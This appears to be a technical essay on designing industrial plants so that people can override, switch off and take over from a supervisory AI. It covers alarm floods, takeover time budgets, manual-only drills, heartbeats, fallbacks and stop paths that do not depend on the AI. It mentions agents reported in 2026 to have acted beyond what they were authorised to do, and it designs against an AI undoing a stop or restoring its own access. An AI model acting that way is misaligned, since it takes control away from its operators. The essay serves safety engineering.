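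An older experiment that Abbas and colleagues review found similar benefits. Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students a system that helped them identify the right procedure for a fault in a nuclear plant, and it cut both errors and decision time by 25%. Good advice evidently helps beginners, but a plant that hires beginners because the advice is good may have operators who can't identify the right procedure themselves when the advice stops.

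### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

Operators can also lose track of a plant they have been running all day. Before the accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators had working controls and about five hours to respond, but they could not see what was going wrong. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated the accident.

On a Sunday morning, lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil, and the storm disrupted several other units. The operators tried to keep running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve at the outlet of one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could leave only through the relief system, which led to the flare. The refinery had modified its plant without assessing the possible consequences, and the flare system could not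 handle so much liquid. At 13:23 a pipe at the flare drum broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people had minor injuries.

In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Nobody can read an alarm, work out what it means and respond in that time. Priorities were little help, because 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms were high priority. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also notes that the control screens gave no overview of the process, and that the crew kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down.

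The decisive clue was that more liquid was going into the vessel than coming out, which meant the valve could not be open. An operator could have seen this on a screen that compared the two flows, but not easily from hundreds of separate alarms.

The Milford Haven accident shows that practice is not enough if operators can't see the fault from the control room. No AI was involved, and nothing in the accident suggests that years of monitoring had dulled the operators' skills. A supervisory AI would have received the same false valve signal, and Alhazmi's tests did not include that kind of fault. If an AI had filtered the alarms, the operators might have had more time to think, but they would have faced all 275 alarms if the filter had failed along with the other systems.

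### A time budget for taking over

Whether people can take over depends on how fast the plant is moving. A designer can check this by starting with the time until a limit and subtracting everything that has to happen first:

$$t_{\text{spare}} = t_{\text{limit}} - (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{orient}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{respond}})$$

Here $t_{\text{orient}}$ is the time the operator needs to find out what state the plant is in, and $t_{\text{respond}}$ is the time the plant needs to react to the operator's correction. If the result is negative, the plant trips before the correction can take effect.

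If a reactor trips at 4.0 bar and its pressure is at 3.0 bar and rising by 0.04 bar a minute, it will trip in 25 minutes. This example allows the operator 15 minutes to get oriented, the low end of Bainbridge's range for operators coming on shift. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Minutes | Operator already following the process | Operator starting cold |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the trip | 25 | 25 |
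| Notice | 2 | 2 |
| Get oriented | 0 | 15 |
| Diagnose | 8 | 8 |
| Act | 3 | 3 |
| Plant responds | 5 | 5 |
| **Time to spare** | **7** | **−8** |

The same person with the same training succeeds in one column and fails in the other. In practice, getting oriented and diagnosing the fault overlap, so the gap would be somewhat smaller. But the rise may speed up as the fault gets worse, which would take time away from both.

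A warning ten minutes earlier would change the −8 to 2. The 5 to 10 minutes of warning that Honeywell reports could therefore change the outcome in a plant like this one, if the operators believe the warning and start work at once.

While a fault stays hidden, the time left to respond runs down. If the AI holds the pressure down until it can no longer compensate, and hands over at 3.5 bar, only 12.5 minutes remain. The operator who has been following the process needs 18 minutes, so is 5.5 minutes short. An AI that hands over only after trying everything else may therefore prevent more abnormal situations but make the rest impossible to recover from.

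The most effective step in this example is to slow the plant down before trying to understand what is wrong. Suppose the operator who starts cold notices the pressure rise after two minutes and cuts production over the next three, which halves the rate of rise. The pressure is then 3.2 bar and will take another 40 minutes to rise the remaining 0.8 bar. Getting oriented, diagnosing, acting and waiting for the plant to respond take 31 minutes, which leaves nine to spare. Bainbridge called this buying time. It works only if the operators have practised the response enough to do it without much thought, and if it is the right response to every fault that might look like this one.

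She favored automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. She thought a manual shutdown could work if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if it can't be made reliable enough, the plant should not be built. More training can't make up for a shorter time to respond, so the plant needs a better automatic fallback.

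### Practice, displays and simulators

Returning an automated task to people at intervals is meant to help them notice when the automation fails. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engine task, and they had to spot the automation's failures. In the first 40 minutes of three half-hour sessions, everyone missed many failures. Some people then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. Once the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never had the task returned to them.

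Ten minutes of manual control is a small demand, but the benefit may be narrow. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people alternated between manual control and automation, with the automated share ranging from none to all of the time. That share had little effect on their awareness or their performance on the main task, compared with the kind of automation they used. It mainly changed their workload. The experiments measured different things, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Handing a task back seems to make people more alert, but there is less reason to think that it teaches them how the plant works.

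Bainbridge suggested letting operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. At the heated reactor, one operator might run the distillation column for half an hour while the AI ran the rest. This would maintain skill best if the operator chose the setpoints and predicted what would happen, since the decline Endsley and Kiris observed came from not having to think. Only approving the AI's suggestions would be easier to schedule but would probably achieve little.

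Bainbridge warned that inserting false faults to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting the system. She cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made every decision and then also had to check the computer.

Better displays help operators get oriented. Showing the margin and the time left before a limit is reached saves the operator from working out the trend during an emergency, and a comparison of flows in and out would have pointed to the shut valve at Milford Haven. None of the experiments described here tested a time-to-limit display by itself, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic and on accidents. The display should also keep working if the AI fails, because an operator who has always used the AI's summary will be worst off if it disappears too. For this reason, Bainbridge liked the suggestion of wiring the main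 readings directly to the panel and leaving the detail to software.

She also suggested that users may learn less about the plant from a display that makes everything obvious, because people remember information better if they have had to think about it. The sensible compromise is probably to make the display as clear as possible for emergencies and have users learn about the plant through practice elsewhere.

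Simulators provide that practice, and they are the only safe way to practise most faults. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process basically behaves, but operators need a realistic one, which costs more, to learn quick, accurate reactions. They can learn to recognise some faults from a still picture of the control panel, but if the clue is how readings change over time, the simulator has to reproduce those changes. Learning to recognise known faults does not prepare operators to choose a response to an unfamiliar one, and simulators cannot be designed to include faults that nobody has thought of.

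For this reason, Bainbridge wanted simulators to teach general strategies. An instructor can choose a fault the trainee has never seen and let them diagnose it from the plant's behavior. She found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then put them in a control room to provide intelligence. Her warning also applies to an AI-directed plant that trains its operators mainly to use the AI.

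Software might also detect when an operator is struggling. Abbas and colleagues trained a model on the plant's readings, its alarms and the students' actions, and report that it predicted failure in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy. A control room could use such a prediction to call a supervisor before the time budget runs out. But the students all worked on one simulated plant with a few known faults, so the model may be less accurate elsewhere. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) cites a review that found no reliable way to measure mental workload across different workplaces. For now it would be unwise to let a program decide that an operator is too overloaded to be in control.

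### Proving that a plant can run without its AI

Each of these remedies improves some part of a takeover, but none shows that a particular crew could run a particular plant if the AI were unavailable until the next day. A 2026 proposal would require crews to prove this by switching off the AI and running the plant safely within agreed limits for 24 to 72 hours. They would repeat the exercise often enough for the result to stay true.

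The clearest measure is how long the crew takes to bring the plant under stable manual control. The proposal suggests a target such as 30 minutes. Observers can also count trips, unanswered alarms, and readings that came close to a limit, compare production and quality with an ordinary week, and record how many extra people were needed. The plant should also report what share of its operators took part, because the best crew can make a poor operation look good.

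Besides testing endurance, a 72-hour drill can include every crew. A 24-hour drill covers only three eight-hour shifts, so a plant with four or five crews would leave some out. The longer drill covers nine shifts and eight handovers. At each handover, one crew has to tell the next what it has been trying and why, which an AI may have been doing for them in its summaries.

Even so, a quiet drill tests the wrong thing. If a plant has one serious abnormal situation a month on average, the chance of meeting one in 72 hours is

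$$1 - e^{-3/30} \approx 0.095$$

or a little under 10%. Nine drills in ten would show only that people can keep a healthy plant running, which its regulatory control mostly does anyway. The plant therefore needs to pair the live drill with faults on a simulator, given to the same crews without the AI and preferably without notice. The live drill shows whether the plant's real screens, procedures and staffing are good enough, and the simulator shows whether the crew can cope when something breaks.

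The direct cost of a drill with the AI switched off need not be large. In an invented example, a plant earns $300,000 a day, of which the AI contributes 3%. Switching the AI off for three days costs $27,000. Two extra operators on each of the nine shifts add 144 hours, or about $11,500 at $80 an hour. If the drill adds a 2% chance of a trip, and a trip stops the plant for two days, the expected loss is another $12,000. The total is about $50,000, less than a fifth of one day's earnings. The cost would be much higher at a plant where the AI contributes more or a trip does lasting damage.

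The 2% deserves more attention than its share of the bill suggests, because a drill deliberately puts less practised people in charge of live equipment, and a trip would leave them with a risky restart. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which operators had disabled several protections. A plant that runs this drill should keep its safety instrumented system fully armed and decide beforehand what will end the exercise. It should start on the simulator, then try one unit for one shift, and move to the whole plant only if that goes well. A crew that fails on the simulator has already shown that it isn't ready to take over, so the owner doesn't need to test it on real equipment.

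Owners will also want to hold the drill in a calm week, with no change of product and their most experienced people on duty. They are right to do so for safety, but the result will overstate how well the plant can run without AI. They could at least publish the conditions with the result, so that readers know "72 hours without AI" was achieved in easy conditions.

The drill result also goes out of date as operators leave. If a plant replaces a fifth of its operators each year, after three years about half of them will have joined since the drill (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). Unless the plant repeats the drill, those newer operators will never have run it without the AI.

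## How is a manual override built so that it works?

When someone switches off the AI to start a drill without it, the next few seconds depend much more on the system's design than on the crew's skill. Engineers have already decided which valves move, which controllers change mode and which computer keeps issuing commands.

In an AI-directed plant, "override" can mean four actions. An operator can reject an action the AI proposes, return one control loop to manual, switch off the supervisory AI, or stop the process. Each leaves the plant in a different state, so each needs its own control on the desk.

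### Refuse, take over, switch off, stop

Suppose the AI at the heated reactor proposes to raise the temperature setpoint by 3 °C. If the AI needs approval, the operator can reject the proposal, and the new setpoint never reaches the control loop. If the AI acts unless someone objects, the operator has to reject the proposal before a timer runs out. After that, the operator can only restore the old setpoint, and the reactor will take a while to cool back down.

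A refusal also needs to last for a set time. Google's cooling AI chose new settings every five minutes, and an AI on that cycle could repeat a rejected proposal 96 times in an eight-hour shift. It must be clear which changes the refusal covers, because changes often depend on each other. If the AI plans to raise both the feed and the heating, and the operator refuses only the heating, the extra feed will chill the reactor.

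*Safe-SDL* (2026), a design framework for laboratories run by AI, borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. The AI submits a request, and the system reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against safety limits, carries out the operation and confirms it. A failure at any point aborts the whole operation and rolls it back. Unlike a database, which can restore its old records exactly, a reactor can't turn acetone back into the feed it came from, so in a plant most of the benefit comes from the checks made before the system carries out the operation.

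Approving every action soon becomes a burden for operators, so the power to refuse works best when it is limited to a few important actions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's operators found it took too much effort and supervision to carry out the AI's recommendations by hand, so they asked for the AI to control the cooling directly.

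To take over a loop, the operator selects manual on the loop's screen. The controller stops calculating the valve position from the temperature error, and the valve stays where it was until the operator moves it. The AI's setpoint for that loop no longer has any effect, but the other loops carry on. Since the controller no longer corrects the temperature, the reactor will get colder if the feed does. An operator who distrusts only the AI's target will usually want to leave the loop in automatic and type in a different setpoint instead.

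The AI has to receive the loop's new mode as an input. Otherwise it will keep trying to regulate the temperature with a valve it no longer controls, and may move the neighbouring setpoints further when the temperature doesn't respond.

Switching the AI off affects every loop it supervises. In a sound design, the local control system first stops accepting the AI's commands. Each loop then changes from the AI's setpoint to a local one, and any half-finished procedure pauses at a defined step. An alarm signals the change. The plant keeps producing, but it has no supervisor until a person takes over.

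The emergency stop acts on the process, and its button should feed the safety instrumented system directly. Safety valves commonly need electrical power to stay in their running position, so when the system cuts the power, springs move them to their safe position. The reactor's feed and heating shut off, and the blowdown valve opens if the pressure requires it. The ordinary controllers must switch to manual at the same moment. If they stayed in automatic, the temperature loop would respond to the falling reactor temperature by fully opening its own heating valve behind the closed safety valve, and the restart would begin with a surge of heat.

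The plant then stays shut down, and releasing the button should not restart anything until someone has deliberately reset the system. Some equipment, such as the cooling-water pumps, has to keep running throughout. A factory robot holding a heavy part may need to brake under power before the power goes off, or it will drop the part.

### Handing a loop back without a jump

People hesitate to take a loop into manual if they expect trouble when they hand it back. The trouble comes from the integral term in the controller. With *u* as the valve opening in percent, *e* as the setpoint minus the reading, and *I* as everything the integral has built up, the rule from the first section shortens to

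$$u = K e + I$$

While a person holds the valve, the controller doesn't use this result, but it still stores a value of *I*. When automatic control resumes, the valve goes wherever the formula puts it. To prevent a jump, the controller has to keep recalculating the integral for as long as the person is in charge:

$$I = u_{\text{manual}} - K e$$

*What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* (McMillan, 2015) gives the same rule from the International Society of Automation's dictionary, with a bias *b* in place of *I*. Engineers call the result bumpless transfer.

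For example, an operator holds a heating valve at 55% while the reactor is 4 °C below its setpoint, and the controller's gain is 2% per °C. The proportional part is 2 × 4 = 8, so the integral has to be 55 − 8 = 47 for automatic control to resume at 55%. The table compares this with two faulty designs. In one, the integral stays at the value it had when the operator took over, here 30. In the other, it keeps accumulating from 30 for an hour while the controller's output is unused. With a time constant *T* of 10 minutes, it adds (2 ÷ 10) × 4 = 0.8 points a minute, or 48 in the hour.

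| What the controller did with *I* in manual | *I* at handback | Valve at handback | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked the operator's valve | 47 | 55% | none |
| Kept the old value | 30 | 38% | 17 points down |
| Went on accumulating for an hour | 78 | 86% | 31 points up |

In the middle case, the reactor is already too cold, yet the handback cuts its heating by almost a third. At 0.8 points a minute, the integral term would take 21 minutes to make up the difference, or somewhat less because its rate rises as the error grows.

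Commercial controllers can do the tracking themselves. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a controller that calculates the required integral automatically, or adjusts a fixed bias if it has no integral action. The course notebook *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* demonstrates the method on a simulated heater that a person holds at 50% power before the controller takes over. The controller in its code keeps running during manual operation and follows the hand-set output so that it can continue from that value.

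The notebook adds two more conditions for a smooth transfer. The setpoint should match the current temperature, and the process should be close to steady. In the notebook's last run, the handover happens at 600 seconds instead of 400 so that the heater can settle.

Engineers disagree about the matching setpoint. Without it, the valve in the example starts at 55% and then opens by about 0.8 points a minute to remove the 4 °C error. If the controller instead takes the present temperature as its target, the valve stays at 55%, but the loop holds the reactor 4 °C colder than intended. Brian Hrankowsky, whose question McMillan answers, estimates that 99% of the people in his plants who say "bumpless" include the matching setpoint. McMillan considers a steady output essential for every loop and the matching setpoint optional. If a plant uses the option, the screen should show that the target has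 changed, because the controller replaces the old one without anyone deciding to change it.

A supervisory AI, one layer above the controllers, needs the same treatment. Suppose the operators cut the feed to 80% during a fault and run there for three hours. If the AI's last plan had the feed at 100%, it would raise the feed by 20 points at once when it resumed control. It should instead start from the current setpoints and change them at a limited rate. At one point a minute, the return takes 20 minutes, which gives the operators time to object. The AI also needs the reason for the cut, which no tracking formula supplies, because if the feed pump is still weak, a gradual return to 100% only delays the next fault.

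Marcie Langelier of the US Navy, speaking at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), wanted designers to settle when a person can override an unmanned aircraft's autonomous decisions and in what sequence. She also listed returning control to the automation afterwards as a problem.

### What the AI may change

An operator who overrides the AI has less to correct if built-in limits have kept the AI from doing much damage. Ordinary controllers already have some of these limits. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, a reference for controllers on a widely used digital network for plant instruments, lists upper and lower limits for each setpoint and limits on how fast it may rise or fall.

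An engineer could use the same list to set careful limits for the operators and still leave the AI with fewer restrictions than they have. The upper and lower limits apply to setpoints that an operator enters, and they cover setpoints from other sources only if engineers select a separate option. The rate limits apply in automatic mode, when the controller uses a local setpoint. In remote output mode, an outside computer sets the output directly, and on a block that drives a valve this bypasses both kinds of limit. Engineers can apply limits to the AI as well by selecting the option that covers other setpoints, removing remote output from the permitted modes, and checking the rate of change separately before a command reaches the loop.

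Fixed limits are crude, since a change that is harmless in the middle of the range may be dangerous near the edge. *Safe-SDL* places a filter between the AI and the equipment that tightens as a limit approaches. For a reactor whose pressure *p* should stay below a ceiling, the filter could require

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \le \gamma\,(p_{\max} - p)$$

With a ceiling of 3.8 bar and γ at 0.05 per minute, the filter lets the pressure rise by at most 0.04 bar a minute at 3.0 bar, but only 0.01 bar a minute at 3.6 bar. If the AI commands more heating than that allows, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies the rule. Otherwise, it passes the command through unchanged.

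The mathematical guarantee that the pressure stays below the ceiling holds only if the reactor model is right, the valves can act fast enough and the sensor is accurate. Safe-SDL supports the method with theory and a review of laboratory systems, but does not test it in a chemical plant. A filter that checks the present moment also needs to be paired with a check over longer periods, because Alhazmi's validator approved a series of moves that were harmless individually but together tripped the plant.

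Google combined several simpler checks. Gamble and Gao report that the AI estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those it was unsure about, and that the company kept it to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which gave up some energy savings.

### When the AI goes silent

An unchanged setpoint may mean that the AI has decided to change nothing or that it has crashed. So the AI sends the local controller a heartbeat, a signal at short, regular intervals, and the controller restarts a timer each time one arrives. If the timer runs out, the controller treats the AI as lost and switches to its fallback. NI's controllers have such a timer for setpoints from an outside computer.

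The time budget in the previous section sets the longest acceptable timeout. An operator who was already following the process had seven minutes to spare, so the timeout can be no longer than that. If the AI sends new setpoints every five minutes and the controller waits for three to go missing, the timeout is 15 minutes. The heartbeat should therefore be separate from the commands and come every few seconds.

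A heartbeat can also continue after the part of the AI that makes decisions has frozen, if a separate program sends the signal. A better heartbeat includes the time of the plant readings used for the latest decision and returns a number that the controller sent a moment earlier. Even that shows only that the AI is running on fresh data. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries. It therefore recommends a second trigger, in which owners set thresholds for performance and safety and return to the non-AI system when the AI's outputs fall below them.

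The designer then has to choose what the loops do. Keeping the last settings can be dangerous, depending on what they are. In Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), John Rezabek describes a near miss with a fired heater that burned refinery gas, whose heating value varied widely. During a start-up, the heater's temperature rose above the instrument's range. The loop controlling the temperature treated the reading as unreliable, switched to manual and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed during the busy start-up, and the heater nearly burned.

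The heater's controller was designed to hold the fuel valve in position so that a broken thermometer reading far too high would not make the control loop cut the fuel unnecessarily. But with the valve held, nothing regulated the temperature. If a supervisory AI stops responding while the sensors still work, the loops should stay in automatic and hold their last setpoints, so that they keep regulating the process.

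Even the last setpoints may be wrong, because the AI might have been halfway through a manoeuvre or its own bad commands might have caused the fallback. The alternative is to move to safe setpoints that engineers have prepared, such as 80% feed at a moderate temperature. This move disturbs the plant, so the loops have to ramp slowly, and someone has to check beforehand that the route is safe from whatever state the plant is in. Google's system, for example, automatically made a smooth transfer to a neutral state if the AI violated a safety constraint.

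| What happened | Sensible fallback for the setpoints |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat lost, plant steady | Hold the last ones |
| Heartbeat lost during a manoeuvre | Finish or reverse the step by fixed logic, then hold |
| AI broke a limit or used stale data | Ramp to the known safe ones |
| Operator switched the AI off | Hold, with the safe ones available at one press |
| No operator has responded after a set time | Ramp to the known safe ones |

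The last row covers the case in which everyone is busy elsewhere, as the crew at the heater was.

By default, the AI regains control of a loop when its signal recovers, so an unreliable network could switch the AI in and out of control every few minutes, perhaps while an operator is correcting the plant by hand. NI's controllers have a "No Return" version of each fallback, which keeps the loop in its fallback mode after the signal recovers. A supervisory AI should use that version, so that it regains control only when an operator readmits it.

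### Who prevails when both command

If a person and an AI can both write to the same setpoint, simple software will use whichever value was written last. If the operator enters 145 °C and the AI writes 150 °C five minutes later, the AI's value replaces the operator's. Each setpoint therefore needs one owner at a time. When an operator changes a setpoint, the operator owns it until they give it back.

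Plant controllers already rank their modes. Rockwell Automation's *Fieldbus Solutions for Integrated Architecture User Manual* ranks the modes for fieldbus loops so that out of service overrides manual, manual overrides remote output, and remote output overrides a remote setpoint. If an operator has selected manual and an AI is sending setpoints, manual prevails. The same document notes that control engineers have traditionally considered cascade a "higher" mode than automatic, and automatic higher than manual, which is close to the reverse. Two competent engineers could therefore implement the specification "the highest mode wins" with opposite results.

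A program can sometimes displace an operator who appears to own a control loop. Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes* describes loops owned by either a program or an operator, with two modes, Override and Hand, that work under either owner but that only a program can request. These modes have good uses, such as an interlock that must act whoever is in charge, but the AI should not be able to request them.

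Ranking a command by whether it moves the plant towards its safe state works better than a general rule that the human always wins, which would let a person cancel a trip by typing in a setpoint. The safety system, an operator, a technician beside the pump and the AI may each move the plant towards its safe state. For commands that start the plant or keep it running, the technician's local switch should take priority, since their hands may be inside the machine, followed by the control room and then the AI. None of them can cancel a trip that is still needed.

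### A stop that doesn't need the AI's help

An off switch for an AI can either send the AI a message telling it to stop or make the local control system reject whatever the AI sends. The first method fails if the AI's program has frozen, its network is down, an intruder has taken it over, or the AI ignores the message. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted beyond what they had authorised, so a stop must not depend on the AI's cooperation.

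A manual override has to reject the AI's commands on equipment that the AI doesn't share. If the off switch is a button on a screen that runs on the AI's server, a server crash will disable the button just when an operator needs it. The override therefore needs its own computer, power supply and wiring. It also needs separate software, so that one faulty update or failed cloud connection can't disable both the override and the AI.

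The arithmetic shows how quickly sharing spoils a stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI and the stop path are each faulty 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, both are faulty together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If one fault in ten comes from something they share, the figure is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011$$

or about nine and a half hours a year. The shared tenth accounts for nearly all of it, so a more reliable button would hardly help.

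Credentials are the easiest of these to forget. If the AI's account can change controller modes, edit limits or grant permissions, then the AI, or anyone who has stolen its password, can undo the stop. The account should be able to write only to a short list of setpoints, and it should not be able to restore its own access after an operator has switched it off. CISA also recommends logging the AI under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, which lets investigators find out afterwards who or what made each change. A plant can protect its most important settings with hardware. Some of the devices NI describes have a switch on the back that blocks every change to their configuration, even from someone with a valid password.

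CISA prefers designs in which plant data flows out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant. That suits an AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. A supervisory AI has to send setpoints to the plant, so it needs at least a restricted inbound connection, and that connection is the natural place for the off switch. The local control system runs the connection, checks each command that comes through it, and can close it without informing the AI.

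Owners who buy an AI as part of a vendor's equipment may be unable to disable it themselves. CISA advises them to negotiate a contract that gives the operator control over AI features and specifies when they can be disabled, and to plan how they would bypass or replace the AI.

### How overrides fail

An operator can press the right button while the equipment is in the wrong mode. Yokogawa's *YVP20S User Manual* lists eight operating modes for equipment on the same kind of network as NI's, and three causes of a mode change: a manual command, a mode change in a linked controller, and a change in the quality of an incoming signal. Only the manual command comes from a person. Controllers on this network store the target mode, which somebody requested, separately from the actual mode, and the two can differ. A screen that shows only the target mode can display "automatic" for a valve that nothing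 is controlling. The screen should show the actual mode prominently, and an alarm should sound whenever that mode changes without an operator's command.

The heater case also involved a problem that no screen would have shown. Rezabek writes in Control that older instruments read accurately past their configured scale, and the controller accepted those readings. Newer instruments flag such readings as uncertain, and the controller rejects them and switches to manual unless a box in the settings prevents it. A technician who replaces a 1999 instrument with the equivalent 2024 model may therefore change what the loop does in an emergency. Rezabek adds that the engineers who understood these options when the systems were new have since moved on or retired.

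An override that nobody tests can be broken for years without anyone noticing, since a plant runs perfectly well with a dead stop button. Suppose the button's circuit fails on average once in ten years. The chance that it has already failed after five years without a test is

$$1 - e^{-5/10} \approx 0.39$$

If the override were tested every year and repaired promptly, it would be out of order about 5% of the time on average. With monthly tests, that would fall to about 0.4%. Each test has to include the final device that the override controls. Somebody has to watch the valve, for example, because a button turning red on the screen only proves that the screen works.

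An override can also work when it shouldn't, letting people bypass a protection that was right. Their past experience usually supports the bypass. If nine trips in ten come from faulty sensors, a crew that ignores all ten will be right nine times. At the plant in the earlier example, which earns $300,000 a day and loses two days to each trip, the crew will also have avoided $5.4 million in losses from needless shutdowns. If ignoring the tenth trip causes a $100 million accident, the policy was terrible, but the crew couldn't have learned that from the first nine.

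A good supervisory AI raises the share of trips that are false. Suppose a plant has nine trips a year, five from real dangers and four from faulty sensors. If the AI prevents four of the five real dangers, one real trip and four false ones remain. The protection system works as well as before, but only one in five of its trips is now real, down from five in nine. The owner has to reduce false trips at the same pace, for example by adding sensors and requiring two out of three to agree, or the crew will learn to distrust the system that protects them from the AI's mistakes.

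Plants need some bypasses because technicians have to test and repair the safety sensors. A sensible bypass covers one function, needs a second person's approval, stays visible on the main screen, and expires automatically at the end of the shift. While it is active, someone watches another instrument that measures the same danger. The AI should be able to detect the bypass so that it can keep further from the limit, but it should not be able to create one.

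### What a person should be unable to override

Some automatic functions have to act before a person could make a decision. At the aircraft workshop, Langelier said the Navy planned to install automatic collision avoidance on board its Triton drone because someone on the ground would not have time to decide how to avoid another aircraft. She thought the interface might have to take some control away from the pilot and grey out information during the manoeuvre, then show the pilot what had happened as soon as possible.

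The case for preventing manual override is strong when a function moves the plant to a safe state, acts faster than a person can think, and guards against irreversible harm. A pressure relief valve meets all three conditions, and because a spring operates it, operators couldn't override it from the control room. The trip at a reactor's hard pressure limit also meets them, as does an interlock that keeps a hatch shut while the vessel behind it is under pressure.

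The case for locking operators out is weaker where the safe state is in doubt. A vibration monitor stops a pump to protect it from damage, but if the pump is cooling a reactor, wrecking it may be much better than stopping it, and an operator needs to be able to keep it running. Designers should therefore lock operators out only where a trip protects people or the containment of something dangerous. Even then, there has to be some way to disable a faulty trip, because sensors fail. Disabling it should require a key and a second signature in advance, so that nobody can do it in the 30 seconds when the temptation to override is greatest.

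A function that can overrule a person also has to be simple enough for engineers to test more or less completely. Collision avoidance is already almost too complex for that, and a language model is far too complex. CISA advises that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international technical guidance that includes surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI. At the reactor, a fixed pressure trip may therefore overrule both the operator and the AI, but the AI may never overrule the operator, however good its record. If its record is better than the operator's, it can warn the operator, show its forecast and ask for confirmation.

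### An acceptance test, in order

CISA recommends that owners test an AI on equipment built for testing, then on realistic hardware away from production, and only after that in the live plant. McMillan asks for realistic process simulations and insists that they cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. The sequence below follows that advice, and its first eight steps run on a simulator connected to controllers of the same model and settings as the plant's. The test should stop if any step fails, because the later steps rely on the earlier ones.

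1. Read the limits, permitted modes and fallback options out of the controllers themselves and compare them with the design. Then send forbidden commands from the AI's account: a setpoint beyond its limit, a change that is too fast, a change of mode, an edit to a limit. The controller should refuse or clip the first two and reject the others.
2. Refuse one of two linked actions. Neither should go ahead, and the proposal should not reappear until the refusal expires.
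3. Take a loop into manual, move the valve, let an error develop, and return the loop to automatic. The valve should resume within one percentage point of where the operator left it. Repeat this with the AI's setpoints after several hours of operation by hand.
4. Have the operator and the AI command the same setpoint within a second of each other, in both orders. The operator's value should stand each time.
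5. Unplug the AI's network. Next, freeze its decision program while the heartbeat continues, and then feed it old data. Time each fallback and check that the loops go to the intended setpoints in the intended mode.
6. Restore the signal. The AI should stay out until an operator readmits it.
7. Switch the AI off at the worst moment the engineers can think of, such as halfway through a staged production cut with a pump already failing. Give the plant to an operator who has seen only the normal screens, and ask which loops are in which mode before they touch anything.
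8. Cut the power to the AI's servers and try every stop. Restore it, log in with the AI's credentials, and try to cancel a stop or create a bypass. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log under the AI's name.
9. During a planned shutdown, press the real emergency stop. Watch each safety valve travel all the way, time it, confirm that the cooling pumps keep running, and check that releasing the button starts nothing.
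10. In the live plant, begin with one loop in a calm hour, then switch the whole AI off for a shift. An ordinary crew should do this without the vendor's engineers in the room, and the safety system should stay armed throughout.

The result applies only to the versions that the crew tested. The crew needs to repeat the affected steps whenever the AI model or an instrument is replaced or a setting is changed. The stop circuits need regular testing even if nothing has changed.

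## What happened when launch ranges automated the decision to destroy a rocket?

Launch ranges are giving up a manual override they relied on for decades. An officer on the ground used to decide whether to destroy a rocket that had strayed off course. Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight safety system (AFSS), equipment that can end the flight under preset rules, with no command from the ground.

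Before automation, launch safety at Cape Canaveral in Florida required a room full of people. If a rocket went the wrong way, "they would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket", Colonel Pat Youngson, the range's chief of safety, said in Air Force Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. Turning the key sent a radio command that set off explosive charges on the rocket and tore open its propellant tanks.

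In the US Space Force, the mission flight control officer makes this decision. Space Systems Command (2022), the part of the Space Force that operates the two national ranges, requires the officer to use tracking data, written mission rules and "sound judgment". Some rules leave little to judge, such as the one for a rocket heading across a line on the map. Other rules leave a lot to the officer's judgment, who may end a flight that is plainly erratic even though it has crossed no line, or one whose condition is unknown if it could still reach a line.

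People have both failed to destroy dangerous rockets and destroyed rockets unnecessarily. O'Callaghan lists several cases in the magazine *Aerospace America*. In 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course at liftoff and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a destruct system, but a retired US Air Force officer says China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the pad. In 2017 a safety officer in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact with it, which Rocket Lab later traced to a programming error in ground equipment. An AFSS doesn't need that radio link, so this error could not have triggered one.

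### The rules on board

Most of the rules concern the predicted impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that instant. Over a flat Earth with no air, a rocket at height *h*, climbing at speed $v_z$ and moving forward at speed $v_x$, would land at

$$x_{\text{impact}} = x + v_x\,t_{\text{fall}}, \qquad t_{\text{fall}} = \frac{v_z + \sqrt{v_z^2 + 2gh}}{g}$$

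where *x* is its present position and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. Suppose the rocket is 40 km up, climbing at 900 m/s and moving forward at 1,200 m/s. It would fall for about 220 seconds and land about 265 km ahead. Real systems also have to allow for the curve and rotation of the Earth.

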